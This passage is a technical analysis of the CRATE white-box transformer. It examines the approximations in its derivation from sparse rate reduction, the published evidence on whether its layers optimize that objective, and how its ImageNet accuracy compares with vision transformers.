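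Yu and colleagues interpret the columns of $A_k(I + \beta A_k^\top A_k)^{-1}$ as the residuals from regressing each projected token on the others. The same expression equals $(I + \beta A_kA_k^\top)^{-1}A_k$, so an exact gradient step multiplies every token by the same matrix. If the subspaces are the axes of the plane, that matrix can only rescale the two coordinates, and any rescaling that brings tokens closer to one axis moves other tokens further from the other axis.

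Approximation 2 gets rid of the $K$ matrix inverses, which Yu and colleagues consider too expensive for large problems. For a small number $x$, $1/(1+x)$ is about $1 - x$. The same expansion for matrices gives

$$\nabla R^c \approx \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\left(A_k - \beta A_kA_k^\top A_k\right).$$

The series behind this approximation converges only if every eigenvalue of $\beta A_k^\top A_k$ is below 1. The nonzero eigenvalues are $p\lambda_i/\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared extent of the projected tokens along direction $i$. These eigenvalues also determine the coding rate, and a direction whose eigenvalue is below 1 contributes less than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ nats to it. The approximation is therefore reliable only when the projected tokens already have a low coding rate.

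Approximation 3 introduces the softmax. In the expression above, $A_k^\top A_k$ contains the dot products between projected tokens, and the product $A_k(A_k^\top A_k)$ replaces each token with a sum of all the tokens, weighted by those dot products. Yu and colleagues want each sum to include only tokens from the same subspace, so they replace $A_k^\top A_k$ with $\mathrm{softmax}(A_k^\top A_k)$, applied to each column, and interpret the resulting weights as soft membership of a group.

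This replacement has no error bound, and the two matrices can be very different. Dot products can be negative and have any sum, but softmax weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, two tokens on the same line through the origin, but on opposite sides of it, lie in the same subspace. If their dot product is strongly negative, the softmax gives them almost no weight in each other's averages, as if they belonged to different groups.

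Approximation 4 simplifies the first term of the gradient by setting $\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z \approx Z$. This is exact if the subspaces are perpendicular and together contain all the tokens. A gradient step of size $\kappa$ then becomes

$$Z^{\ell+1/2} = (1 - \kappa\beta)Z^\ell + \kappa\beta\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z^\ell),$$

$$\mathrm{MSSA}(Z) = \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\,(U_k^\top Z)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left((U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\right).$$

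The superscript $\ell + 1/2$ marks the tokens halfway through layer $\ell$. MSSA stands for multi-head subspace self-attention, or subspace attention for short. It has the form of ordinary attention, except that $U_k^\top$ produces the queries, keys and values. Yu and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton suggested in 2021 that the query, key and value matrices be made equal, and say that their derivation "confirms this mathematically". That overstates the result, because the derivation reaches the softmax only through approximation 3. The shared matrix is better justified, since $U_k$ is the only matrix that appears in each term of the gradient.

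### Changes between the derivation and the code

The formula above is equation 10 of the 2023 paper, but the layer that Yu and colleagues go on to define, in equation 18, is

$$Z^{\ell+1/2} = Z^\ell + \mathrm{MSSA}(Z^\ell).$$

Approximation 5 removes the shrinkage factor $1 - \kappa\beta$ in front of the tokens. If $\kappa\beta = 1/2$, the derived step is $\tfrac{1}{2}Z + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$, which is half the implemented one, so the output tokens point in the same direction but have different lengths. This has little effect on the next block, because the code normalizes each token first, but it changes $R^c$, which grows with token length.

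Approximation 6 replaces the output matrix. The derivation maps each head's result back to the token space through $\beta U_k$, the same basis that extracted it, but the code uses a free matrix $W$ that is not tied to the subspaces. Yu and colleagues explain that this makes training much faster. When they put the derived matrix back into CRATE-Base, the second largest of their four models, its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell from 70.8% to 63.3%. But $W$ can map a head's output into a different subspace or reverse its sign, so the block no longer needs to resemble a gradient descent step on $R^c$.

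Approximation 7 covers the remaining differences in the attention code. The code divides the dot products by $\sqrt{p}$, as an ordinary transformer does, and applies layer normalization with learned scales and offsets. It also leaves the $U_k$ unconstrained, so it doesn't force their columns to be perpendicular and of length 1 or keep the subspaces of different heads apart.

### One attention step on four tokens

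A small example makes it possible to follow these approximations in numbers. Let the subspaces be the two axes of the plane, and take the tokens $(1, 0.1)$, $(1, -0.1)$, $(0.1, 1)$ and $(-0.1, -1)$. The first two are near the horizontal axis and the last two near the vertical one. Set $\beta = 1$, keep the derived output matrix, and leave out layer normalization. (Dividing by $\sqrt{p}$ changes nothing, because $p = 1$.)

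In the head for the horizontal axis, the projections are 1, 1, 0.1 and −0.1. The scores for the first token are its own projection, 1, times each of these numbers. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.365, 0.365, 0.148 and 0.122, and the weighted average of the projections is 0.733. In the head for the vertical axis, the projections are 0.1, −0.1, 1 and −1. The first token's scores are now only 0.01, −0.01, 0.1 and −0.1, so the weights are nearly equal and the average is 0.050. Adding these results to the token gives

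$$(1, 0.1) + (0.733, 0.050) = (1.733, 0.150).$$

A token's off-axis share is the size of its smaller coordinate divided by the size of its larger one. The step lowers the first token's share from 0.100 to 0.087 and makes the token 73% longer. The table gives the results for all four tokens and for the same tokens at twice the length, all of which start with a share of 0.100.

| Token | After the step | Off-axis share | After the step, if all tokens start twice as long | Off-axis share |
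|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.1)$ | $(1.73, 0.15)$ | 0.087 | $(3.96, 0.60)$ | 0.151 |
| $(1, -0.1)$ | $(1.73, -0.15)$ | 0.087 | $(3.96, -0.60)$ | 0.151 |
| $(0.1, 1)$ | $(0.63, 1.47)$ | 0.427 | $(1.40, 3.93)$ | 0.357 |
| $(-0.1, -1)$ | $(0.37, -1.47)$ | 0.256 | $(0.60, -3.93)$ | 0.152 |

At the original token lengths, only the first two tokens move closer to their axis. When all tokens are twice as long, the off-axis share of these two rises as well. The softmax produces an average, so the main part of a token can't gain more than the largest projection in its head, and its relative gain rises only from 73% to 98%. In the other head, where the scores are small, the output is roughly the token's projection multiplied by the mean squared projection of all the tokens. That mean quadruples when the tokens double in length, and the relative gain of the off-axis part rises from 50% to 199%. The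 two gains are equal when the tokens are about 1.3 times their original length. A trained CRATE can end up on either side of this point, since the layer normalization scales and the size of the $U_k$ are learned.

The third and fourth tokens move away from their axis at both lengths. In the head for the horizontal axis, their scores are close to zero, so each receives roughly the plain average of the projections, which is 0.5 because the first two tokens are both on the positive side of the axis. This violates the Gaussian model's assumption that each group has mean zero. The first two tokens avoid this problem because the second group does have mean zero.

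An exact gradient step would leave all four shares at 0.100. The squared coordinates along each axis add up to 2.02, so the exact step multiplies both coordinates of every token by $1 - \kappa/3.02$. Truncating the series changes this factor to $1 + 1.02\kappa$, which lengthens the tokens instead of shortening them, because 2.02 is outside the series' range of convergence. Truncation still leaves the shares at 0.100, so the softmax causes every change of direction in the table, whether helpful or harmful.

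The shrinkage factor also affects whether the step lowers $R^c$. With the factor and $\kappa = 1/2$, $R^c$ falls from 1.11 nats to 0.85, but without the factor it rises to 1.85. More generally, the attention step can provably raise $R^c$.

### The sparse coding block

The second half of the layer is meant to make the tokens sparse while keeping them spread out, by reducing $\lambda\|Z\|_0 - R(Z)$. The gradient of $R$ contains another matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues again want to avoid.

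Approximation 8 removes $R$ from the problem. Assume that there is a square dictionary $D$ whose columns are nearly perpendicular and of length 1, and look for a new token set with $Z^{\ell+1/2} = DZ^{\ell+1}$. Multiplying by such a matrix is nearly a rotation, which leaves the coding rate unchanged:

$$R(Z^{\ell+1}) \approx R(DZ^{\ell+1}) = R(Z^{\ell+1/2}).$$

If $R$ is the same for every candidate, the only remaining task is to find the candidate with the fewest nonzero entries. Neither half of the layer contains a step designed to increase $R$, because the derivation leaves $R$ out of the attention block and treats it as constant in the sparse coding block.

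A square dictionary with independent columns also allows only one solution, $Z^{\ell+1} = D^{-1}Z^{\ell+1/2}$, so there is no sparser one to choose. In ordinary sparse coding, the dictionary usually has more columns than a token has entries, so many codes can represent the same token. CRATE's tokens can become sparse only if training produces a suitable $D$ or if the equation holds only approximately.

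Approximation 9 allows for the second possibility. It replaces the count of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values, turns the equation into a penalty on the reconstruction error, and requires codes without negative entries:

$$\min_{Z \ge 0}\; \lambda\|Z\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|Z^{\ell+1/2} - DZ\|_F^2 .$$

Statisticians call this problem the LASSO. Gregor and LeCun unrolled the same problem in 2010, but without the ban on negative entries. With the ban, each entry of the code indicates how much of its dictionary column is present in the token. Yu and colleagues adopted the ban partly because it had helped in earlier classification experiments.

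Approximation 10 is to take a single step of ISTA, with the tokens themselves as the starting point:

$$Z^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(Z^{\ell+1/2} + \eta D^\top(Z^{\ell+1/2} - DZ^{\ell+1/2}) - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones and $\eta$ is the step size. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, which is what ISTA's shrinkage amounts to when codes can't be negative. The published code fixes both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ at 0.1. If $D$ is exactly orthogonal, the step simplifies to

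$$Z^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(0.9\,Z^{\ell+1/2} + 0.1\,D^\top Z^{\ell+1/2} - 0.01\right).$$

The output is then mostly the old token, with a tenth of the new code mixed in. Suppose the token is $(0.71, 0.71)$, the dictionary's first column points in the same direction, and the second column is perpendicular to it. The LASSO solution is $(0.9, 0)$, which uses one column. A single step gives $(0.73, 0.63)$, which uses both, and the second entry would take 20 steps with the same dictionary to reach zero. CRATE can't repeat the step this way because the next layer has a different dictionary. However, a trained $D$ doesn't have to be orthogonal, and a larger one would change the tokens more in a single step.

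The restriction to non-negative codes also conflicts with the next layer's attention block, whose derivation assumes tokens drawn from Gaussians with mean zero. The tokens that block receives have no negative entries. Layer normalization subtracts the average entry of each token, so tokens have both positive and negative entries again. But it doesn't subtract the average token, so the mean of the tokens can still be nonzero, as the first group's was in the four-token example.

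Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of the LASSO "is nonetheless not backed up by rigorous theoretical justification". In an appendix they derive an alternative that keeps $R$ in the problem. They bound the curvature of $R$, replace it with a simpler quadratic function, and take one step on the result. If the tokens entering the block have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, the step is

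$$Z^{\ell+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\left(1 + \frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\right)D^\top Z^{\ell+1/2} - \frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\mathbf{1}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{d}{N\epsilon^2}.$$

The expansion term remains as a factor slightly above 1, which lengthens all tokens equally. It does nothing more specific because, for tokens of length 1, perpendicular tokens already have the highest possible $R$. This version also has no skip connection, so the output is a code in the new dictionary rather than a mixture of old and new coordinates. Yu and colleagues tested it in CRATE-Base and measured 68.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for the LASSO version.

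### A CRATE layer beside a ViT layer

The finished layer has the same overall structure as a ViT layer, with attention and a skip connection followed by a block that processes each token separately. The table compares the two for tokens of length 768, as in ViT-Base. The parameter counts leave out biases and layer normalization.

| Operation | ViT layer | Parameters | CRATE layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
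| Queries, keys and values | Three separate matrices per head | 1.77 million | One shared matrix per head | 0.59 million |
| Combining the heads | Free matrix | 0.59 million | Free matrix $W$ (in the derivation, the $U_k$ again) | 0.59 million |
| Skip connection around attention | Adds the block's input | None | Adds the block's input | None |
| Matrices in the second block | Two, with an inner width of 3,072 | 4.72 million | One square dictionary, used with its transpose | 0.59 million |
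| Nonlinear function in the second block | Between the two matrices | None | ReLU on the final result | None |
| Skip connection around the second block | Adds the input after the block has finished | None | Adds the input inside the ReLU | None |
| Whole layer | | 7.08 million | | 1.77 million |

A CRATE layer has a quarter of the parameters of a ViT layer of the same width. Twelve such layers, plus the patch embedding, position vectors, normalization parameters and a 1,000-class classifier, have 22.80 million parameters in total, which matches the figure Yu and colleagues report for CRATE-Base. ViT-Base has 86 million.

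Most of the saving is in the second block. A ViT expands each token there to four times its length and then shrinks it back, while CRATE's square dictionary keeps the length the same. CRATE-α later enlarged the dictionary.

The shared matrix also restricts the attention scores. A token's score with itself is its squared projected length, so if all projections in a head are equally long, no other token can score higher. In a ViT, separate query and key matrices allow a head to give a token a low score with itself and a high score with tokens unlike it. A CRATE head can only give high scores to tokens with similar projections, although the free matrix $W$ can map the result to any direction.

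CRATE's attention, like a ViT's, lets every patch draw on every other patch. Models that predict text need a causal version, in which a token can use only the tokens before it. Buchanan and colleagues added a derivation of a causal CRATE to the 2026 edition of their textbook.

### Reversing the layers to build a decoder

Yu and colleagues also derive a decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from its tokens. They start from a theorem that, for tokens very close to the subspaces, a step down the gradient of $R^c$ moves each token towards the nearest subspace, much as denoising does. The theorem assumes that tokens are assigned to subspaces at random and that the network's dimensions are like those of practical transformers, so it doesn't cover the four tokens in the plane, where the exact step moves every token towards the origin. Treating compression as denoising lets them describe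 it as a continuous process and run it backwards, which reverses the sign of the gradient. A decoder layer undoes the two halves of an encoder layer in reverse order. It first multiplies the tokens by a matrix $E$ to reverse the sparse coding, then subtracts subspace attention where the encoder added it: $\tilde Z^{\ell+1} = E\tilde Z^\ell - \mathrm{MSSA}(E\tilde Z^\ell)$. The derivation suggests reusing the encoder's dictionaries and subspaces in reverse order, but Yu and colleagues learn separate ones because each decoder layer only approximately inverts its counterpart.

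## Whether CRATE's layers optimize the objective they come from

Deriving a CRATE layer from sparse rate reduction takes ten approximations, and the training loss depends only on the class labels, so nothing guarantees that the layer improves sparse rate reduction. Whether it does has to be measured, and the two groups that have measured it disagree on important points.

### Measurements on ImageNet

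Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 ImageNet-1K images through trained models. At every layer, they measured $R^c$ immediately after attention, using that layer's own subspaces, and the share of nonzero entries after the sparse coding block. In CRATE-Small, both fall through most of the layers, but the share of nonzero entries rises again at the last layer. They attribute this rise to the linear classifier that follows. They suggest that the classifier needs to combine several features to recognize a class, and that classes share some of these features.

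The other three model sizes behave similarly, and deeper models tend to reduce both quantities further. An untrained network reduces neither quantity effectively, but the reductions become much stronger as training proceeds. Yu and colleagues conclude that CRATE "aligns well with the original design goals".

They also checked an assumption behind the attention formula, that the subspaces of different heads are nearly perpendicular. The learned subspaces in CRATE-Tiny roughly satisfy it, more closely in deeper layers. But they rescaled the columns of each $U_k$ to length 1 before this comparison, so the comparison does not show whether the columns originally had that length.

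Between one point on the $R^c$ curve and the next, the tokens pass through a sparse coding block, normalization and another attention block, and the subspaces change as well. Any of these could cause the fall in $R^c$. Even if the tokens stayed the same, $R^c$ would drop if the next layer's $U_k$ had shorter columns. Testing the attention block alone requires computing $R^c$ before and after it with the same subspaces.

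The curves also omit $R$, which is supposed to stay large. Shrinking all the tokens lowers both $R^c$ and $R$, so a falling $R^c$ does not by itself mean that sparse rate reduction has improved.

Yu and colleagues took the same measurements on ordinary ViTs and found that they do not optimize the objective, which suggests that not every trained transformer shows the pattern seen in CRATE. However, counts of exact zeros are hard to compare between the two, because a ViT's MLP block ends with a matrix multiplication, which almost never produces a zero, whereas CRATE's block ends with a ReLU, which produces many. Yu and colleagues therefore also counted the ViT entries smaller than 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The compression term is also hard to compare, because a ViT head has three matrices where CRATE has one, and it isn't obvious which of them should define the subspace.

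### The objection from the missing term

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) make the most direct challenge in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, arguing that CRATE's attention step raises $R^c$ when it is meant to lower it.

A single number is enough to see why. Take one token $z$ in one dimension, with $\beta = 1$. Then

$$R^c(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + z^2), \qquad \nabla R^c(z) = \frac{z}{1 + z^2} \approx z - z^3 .$$

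At $z = 1$, the exact gradient is 0.5, so a step of size 1 leads to $z = 0.5$ and lowers $R^c$ from 0.35 to 0.11. Subtracting the approximate gradient's first-order term, $z$, shortens the token, while subtracting its second-order term, $-z^3$, lengthens it. CRATE's layer keeps only the second-order term, so its step gives $z + z^3 = 2$ and raises $R^c$ to 0.80. The version with the softmax also gives 2, because attention on a single token returns $z$.

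The shrinkage factor $1 - \kappa\beta$, which the implemented layer leaves out, comes from the first-order term. With the factor included, the result would be $(1 - \kappa)z + \kappa z = z$ for any step size, so the token would not move. The objection therefore applies to the implemented layer and not to the derived formula, which only fails to make progress in this example. Yu and colleagues also omit the factor from the complete layer in their longer paper.

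Other starting points reveal a second problem. The table gives $R^c$ after one step of each kind.

| Starting $z$ | $R^c$ at the start | Exact gradient | Both terms of the expansion | Second-order term only | CRATE's step, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 2.09 | 2.31 | 1.42 |

For a short token, the two-term expansion is almost as good as the exact gradient, and the problem comes entirely from dropping the first-order term. For a long token, the expansion fails even with both terms. Together they form the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}(z^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z^4)$, which is never larger than $R^c$. This function peaks at $z = 1$ and then falls without limit, so gradient descent on it makes a token longer than 1 even longer.

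### A simulation with twelve attention layers

Hu and colleagues tested the attention step in a simulation without the sparse coding block or any training. They drew 196 tokens of length 384 from a Gaussian distribution and passed them through 12 layers with six heads each. The subspaces were random and orthonormal, the step size was 1, and $\epsilon$ was set so that $\beta = 1$. At every layer they computed $R^c$ before and after the step with the same subspaces, a comparison missing from the ImageNet curves, and found that the step increased $R^c$ each time.

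They then repeated the simulation with other versions of the step. Exact gradient descent lowered $R^c$ from layer to layer, as expected. The second-order term alone raised it, with or without the softmax, and so did the expansion with both terms.

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the missing first-order term, but restoring it did not help in their own simulation, probably because of the size of the tokens. The expansion converges only if the eigenvalues of $\beta A_k^\top A_k$ are below 1. If the Gaussian entries had variance 1, the nonzero eigenvalues would average 196, the number of tokens, and the simulation would be far into the range covered by the last row of the table. Layer normalization initially gives tokens entries of the same average size, so a real CRATE with $\beta = 1$ also starts far outside the range where the expansion is valid. Restoring the shrinkage factor would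 therefore not be enough to make its attention step a reliable descent step.

### Normalization and the ReLU

A complete CRATE layer does more than the simulation. Hu and colleagues also trained full models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. They used the CRATE-Tiny configuration, with 12 layers and tokens of length 384. At every layer they computed

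$$\lambda\|Z\|_0 + R^c(Z \mid U) - R(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1,$$

which is sparse rate reduction with the sign reversed, so lower values are better. Before any training, this SRR measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose over the last three. Most of the network thus improved the objective even though its attention step, taken alone, raises $R^c$.

Layer normalization is part of the explanation. The simulation had none, so its tokens could grow from layer to layer. In the code in Yu and colleagues' longer paper, normalization comes before each block, and the skip connection around attention adds the normalized tokens to its output. If attention doubles every token, the next normalization undoes the doubling.

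This answers the objection only for length. A fixed length does not ensure that tokens move towards their subspaces. In the earlier example with four tokens in the plane, attention moved two tokens towards their axis and two away from it. If we rescale all four to their original length afterwards, $R^c$ barely changes, from 1.105 to 1.103 nats.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the ReLU at the end of the sparse coding block contributes to the compression, although they leave the question to future work. When positive and negative entries are equally common and equally large, the ReLU sets half of them to zero and removes half of the squared length, which tends to lower $R^c$. This happens with any dictionary, even a random one, so zeros at a block's output are weak evidence of sparse coding. The ImageNet measurements give better evidence, because the share of nonzero entries keeps falling from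 layer to layer.

To examine how much the sparse coding step contributes, Yu and colleagues also changed its step size in CRATE-Base and retrained the model on ImageNet-1K. Reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.02 lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 70.7%, while raising it to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 66.7%. Changing the sparsity weight $\lambda$ from 0.02 to 0.5 lowered it by 0.3 points. This does not prove that the step is unimportant, because training can partly compensate for a small step size with a larger dictionary. But accuracy evidently does not depend much on how strongly each layer is set to promote sparsity.

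In the derivation, compression is left to attention. If the ReLU does lower $R^c$, the two blocks do not divide the work this way. CRATE could still improve the overall objective, but its description as white-box depends on each block serving the purpose given in the derivation.

Yu and colleagues describe their blocks as the simplest choices available and say that better ones could replace them without changing the framework, as long as each new part keeps "the same conceptual role". This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that an approximation is crude, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hu and colleagues, who question whether the attention block performs its role at all.

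### What training does to the objective

The findings disagree most about the effect of training. Yu and colleagues found that CRATE reduces $R^c$ and the share of nonzero entries more effectively after training than before. Hu and colleagues found that the SRR measure gets worse during training at every layer of every version of CRATE they tried, except in the last few layers of one version. In their interpretation, an untrained network compresses too much and discards useful information, and training partly reverses this to obtain features that suit the task.

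The two findings are not flatly contradictory. One is mostly about how much the quantities fall from layer to layer, and the other about their level at a given layer. A curve can move up as a whole and still slope down more steeply. The two groups also studied different things:

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Models followed during training | CRATE-Base | CRATE-Tiny and three variants |
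| Quantity | $R^c$ and share of nonzero entries, separately | $\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 + R^c - R$, as one sum |
| Where in the layer | $R^c$ after attention, nonzero entries after sparse coding | Everything at the end of the layer |
| Untrained network | Reduces neither quantity effectively | Lowers the sum over the first nine layers |
| Effect of training | Larger reductions | Higher sum at almost every layer |

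The weighting of the sum may matter most. A token with 384 entries can contribute as much as 38.4 to the sparsity term. With $\beta = 1$ and tokens of the length that layer normalization initially produces, $R$ cannot exceed about 3.9 nats per token. Changing the share of nonzero entries by ten percentage points therefore changes the sum about as much as moving $R$ across its entire range, so the sum may mostly be a count of nonzero entries.

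That would not remove the conflict, because the CIFAR models would then have become less sparse during training while the ImageNet models became sparser. $R^c$ may instead have risen in the CIFAR models because training enlarged the $U_k$, which nothing in the code prevents. Hu and colleagues plot only the sum, so their curves don't show which term was responsible.

Either way, their result is evidence against a claim the derivation depends on, that training for an ordinary task fits each layer's subspaces to its tokens. If training did this reliably, we would expect it to improve the objective, or at least not to make it worse at nearly every layer.

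### Variants that follow the objective more or less closely

If optimizing sparse rate reduction is what makes CRATE work, versions that follow the derivation more closely should classify images more accurately. Hu and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10, training each from scratch for 200 epochs. All use the CRATE-Tiny configuration and differ in the sign of the attention term or in the output matrix, which combines the attention heads' results. In the derivation, the output matrix is $U = [U_1, \dots, U_K]$.

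| Version | Attention term | Output matrix | Parameters | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C ("conceptual") | Added | $U$, as derived | 3.94 million | 76.87% |
| CRATE-Fix | Added | Random and never trained | 3.94 million | 80.73% |
| CRATE-N ("negative") | Subtracted | $U$, as derived | 3.94 million | 81.52% |
| CRATE-Identity | Added | Identity matrix | 3.94 million | 83.18% |
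| CRATE-T ("transpose") | Added | $U^\top$ | 3.94 million | 85.49% |
| CRATE | Added | Free, learned matrix | 5.71 million | 86.67% |

CRATE-N corrects the direction of the step by subtracting the attention term, so the step lowers $R^c$. It scores 4.65 points higher than CRATE-C with no additional parameters. On CIFAR-100 the gain is larger, from 43.40% to 55.11%. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that following the objective more faithfully helps the model classify new images.

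The rest of the table suggests otherwise. Replacing the derived output matrix with random numbers gains 3.86 points, almost as much as correcting the sign, and using no output matrix gains 6.31. CRATE-T gains 8.62 points, but its transposed matrix doesn't come from the objective and doesn't return each head's result to its own subspace. The original CRATE does best, with 1.77 million more parameters and a freely learned output matrix. All of these results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that the derived combination of $U$ and a plus sign is unusually bad and almost any change improves it.

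It is also doubtful that CRATE-N serves the purpose of the derivation. In the example with one number, its step gives $z - z = 0$, which minimizes $R^c$ but erases the token. With many tokens, CRATE-N subtracts from each token an average dominated by the tokens most similar to it, so it removes what similar tokens have in common. Denoising is supposed to pull similar tokens together instead. Lowering $R^c$ in this way is of little use when no step in the layer is designed to keep $R$ high.

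Hu and colleagues list as one limitation of their study that CRATE-N is less accurate than CRATE-T, and say that the role of each component needs closer study. They report one accuracy per version, so the smaller differences may partly be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of almost ten points between CRATE-C and CRATE, especially as the derived matrix also lowered CRATE-Base's accuracy on ImageNet by 7.5 points.

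### Sparse rate reduction as a predictor and as a training penalty

The objective could be useful even if the layers don't optimize it well. Hu and colleagues tested whether it predicts the generalization gap, the difference between a model's loss on new images and its loss on the training images. They trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths, two dropout settings and four versions of CRATE. They stopped training each model when its training loss reached 0.01 and averaged its SRR measure over all layers.

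They compared the measure with the gap using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that the two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. Among models of width 384, half of the total, $\tau$ was 0.445, the highest value for any of the 23 measures compared. Leaving ties aside, the model with the lower SRR measure had the smaller gap in about 72% of pairs. The inverse of the classification margin, which is large when a model only narrowly prefers the correct class, came second with a $\tau$ of 0.415.

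At width 768 the value was 0.407, still the highest. But much of the relationship at width 384 came from differences between versions of CRATE, where $\tau$ was 0.714. At width 768 the corresponding $\tau$ was only 0.375, lower than the 0.573 for a measure of how well a model tolerates random changes to its weights. Hu and colleagues also trained the models with layer normalization but removed it when computing the measures, so the scored tokens may differ from those the trained models use.

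This correlation is across finished models with the same training loss, so it can hold even though the SRR measure rises while a single model trains. But it doesn't show that a low SRR measure causes a small gap, because the versions of CRATE also differ in many other ways.

Adding the SRR measure to the training loss is a more direct test of cause and effect. Hu and colleagues did so with a small weight of 0.001 and, to save computation, applied the penalty only to the last layer. They blocked its gradient from reaching earlier layers. Accuracy rose for all four versions on both datasets, but the gains were smallest for the best models:

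| Version | CIFAR-10, without and with penalty | Gain | CIFAR-100, without and with penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | 76.87% → 77.61% | 0.74 | 43.40% → 44.53% | 1.13 |
| CRATE-N | 81.52% → 81.91% | 0.39 | 55.11% → 55.62% | 0.51 |
| CRATE-T | 85.49% → 85.52% | 0.03 | 60.59% → 60.69% | 0.10 |
| CRATE | 86.67% → 86.79% | 0.12 | 62.40% → 62.52% | 0.12 |

A gain of 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 12 of its 10,000 test images, which is too few to mean much without repeated runs. Penalizing the second layer instead of the last raised CRATE's accuracy by 0.36 points, but penalizing the eighth lowered it by 0.03. When Hu and colleagues chose a layer at random during training, so that the penalty acted on the whole network over time, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.9 points in all four versions. An objective meant to guide every layer would ideally help most when applied to all of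 them, though the changing target may have disturbed training.

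## CRATE's ImageNet accuracy against vision transformers

The claim that CRATE's performance is "very close" to that of ViTs rests mainly on a comparison of four CRATE models with two ViTs. Yu and colleagues trained all six from scratch on ImageNet-1K, with images 224 pixels wide:

| Model | Layers | Token length | Parameters | Multiplications per image (estimate) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
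| CRATE-Tiny | 12 | 384 | 6.09 million | 1.8 billion | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 12 | 576 | 13.12 million | 3.8 billion | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 12 | 768 | 22.80 million | 6.4 billion | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 77.64 million | 21.9 billion | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 12 | 192 | 5.72 million | 1.3 billion | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 12 | 384 | 22.05 million | 4.6 billion | 72.4% |

The longer paper reports the same accuracies. Neither paper reports the amount of computation, so the estimates here come from the layer dimensions and the published code. For ViT, they use the standard dimensions, which fit the parameter counts.

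At about 22 million parameters, CRATE-Base is 1.6 points behind ViT-Small, a gap that can fairly be called "very close". At about 6 million parameters, CRATE-Tiny is 4.8 points behind ViT-Tiny, which is too large a gap for that description. CRATE-Large has nearly 14 times as many parameters as ViT-Tiny but is 0.2 points less accurate. The gaps are similar on ImageNet ReaL, a relabelled version of the test images, where CRATE-Base trails ViT-Small by 1.9 points and CRATE-Tiny trails ViT-Tiny by 4.3.

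Yu and colleagues also point out that CRATE improves with every increase in size, while larger ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K do not always improve. But CRATE's gains shrink quickly. Accuracy rises by 2.5 points from Tiny to Small, 1.6 from Small to Base, and only 0.5 from Base to Large, which has more than three times as many parameters as Base.

Yu and colleagues are more cautious in the longer paper, where they call CRATE's performance "slightly worse than existing black-box models" and write that "a gap persists".

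### Matching by parameters, dimensions or computation

The size of the accuracy gap depends on which models we treat as equivalent. A CRATE layer has a quarter of the parameters of a ViT layer of the same width, so CRATE can use token vectors twice as wide as those of a ViT with the same number of layers and parameters. CRATE-Base and ViT-Small match in this way, and each has 21.2 million parameters in its layers.

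Comparing models with similar parameter counts makes sense if the main constraint is the memory needed to store them. To measure the effect of replacing the standard blocks with the derived ones, it is better to keep the token dimension and the number of layers fixed. CRATE-Tiny and ViT-Small both have 12 layers and a token dimension of 384, and their ImageNet accuracies differ by 5.7 points.

CRATE and ViT models of the same name have the same dimensions only at the Base and Large sizes. In the longer paper's list of configurations, for example, ViT-Tiny appears beside CRATE-Tiny, but its tokens have half as many dimensions. Yu and colleagues report no Base or Large ViT trained on ImageNet-1K alone.

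Computation gives a third answer. CRATE's sparse coding block uses every parameter in its dictionary twice. With $N$ tokens of length $d$, the number of multiplications per token in one layer is about

$$4d^2 + 2Nd \;\text{ for CRATE}, \qquad 12d^2 + 2Nd \;\text{ for ViT}.$$

The term $2Nd$ covers the dot products between tokens and the weighted averages, neither of which uses parameters. A CRATE layer thus needs more than a third of the computation of a ViT layer with the same token length. CRATE-Base needs about 40% more computation than ViT-Small, while CRATE-Small, the closest match, needs about 18% less.

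| Matched by | CRATE model | ViT model | CRATE's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, about 6 million | Tiny, 66.7% | Tiny, 71.5% | 4.8 points |
| Parameters, about 22 million | Base, 70.8% | Small, 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| Layers and token length | Tiny, 66.7% | Small, 72.4% | 5.7 points |
| Computation, approximately | Small, 69.2% | Small, 72.4% | 3.2 points |

Interpolating between CRATE-Small and CRATE-Base suggests that a CRATE model with the same computation as ViT-Small would score just under 70%, about 2.6 points below ViT-Small. Yu and colleagues emphasize the comparison at 22 million parameters, which is the most favourable to CRATE of the four.

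### The training recipe

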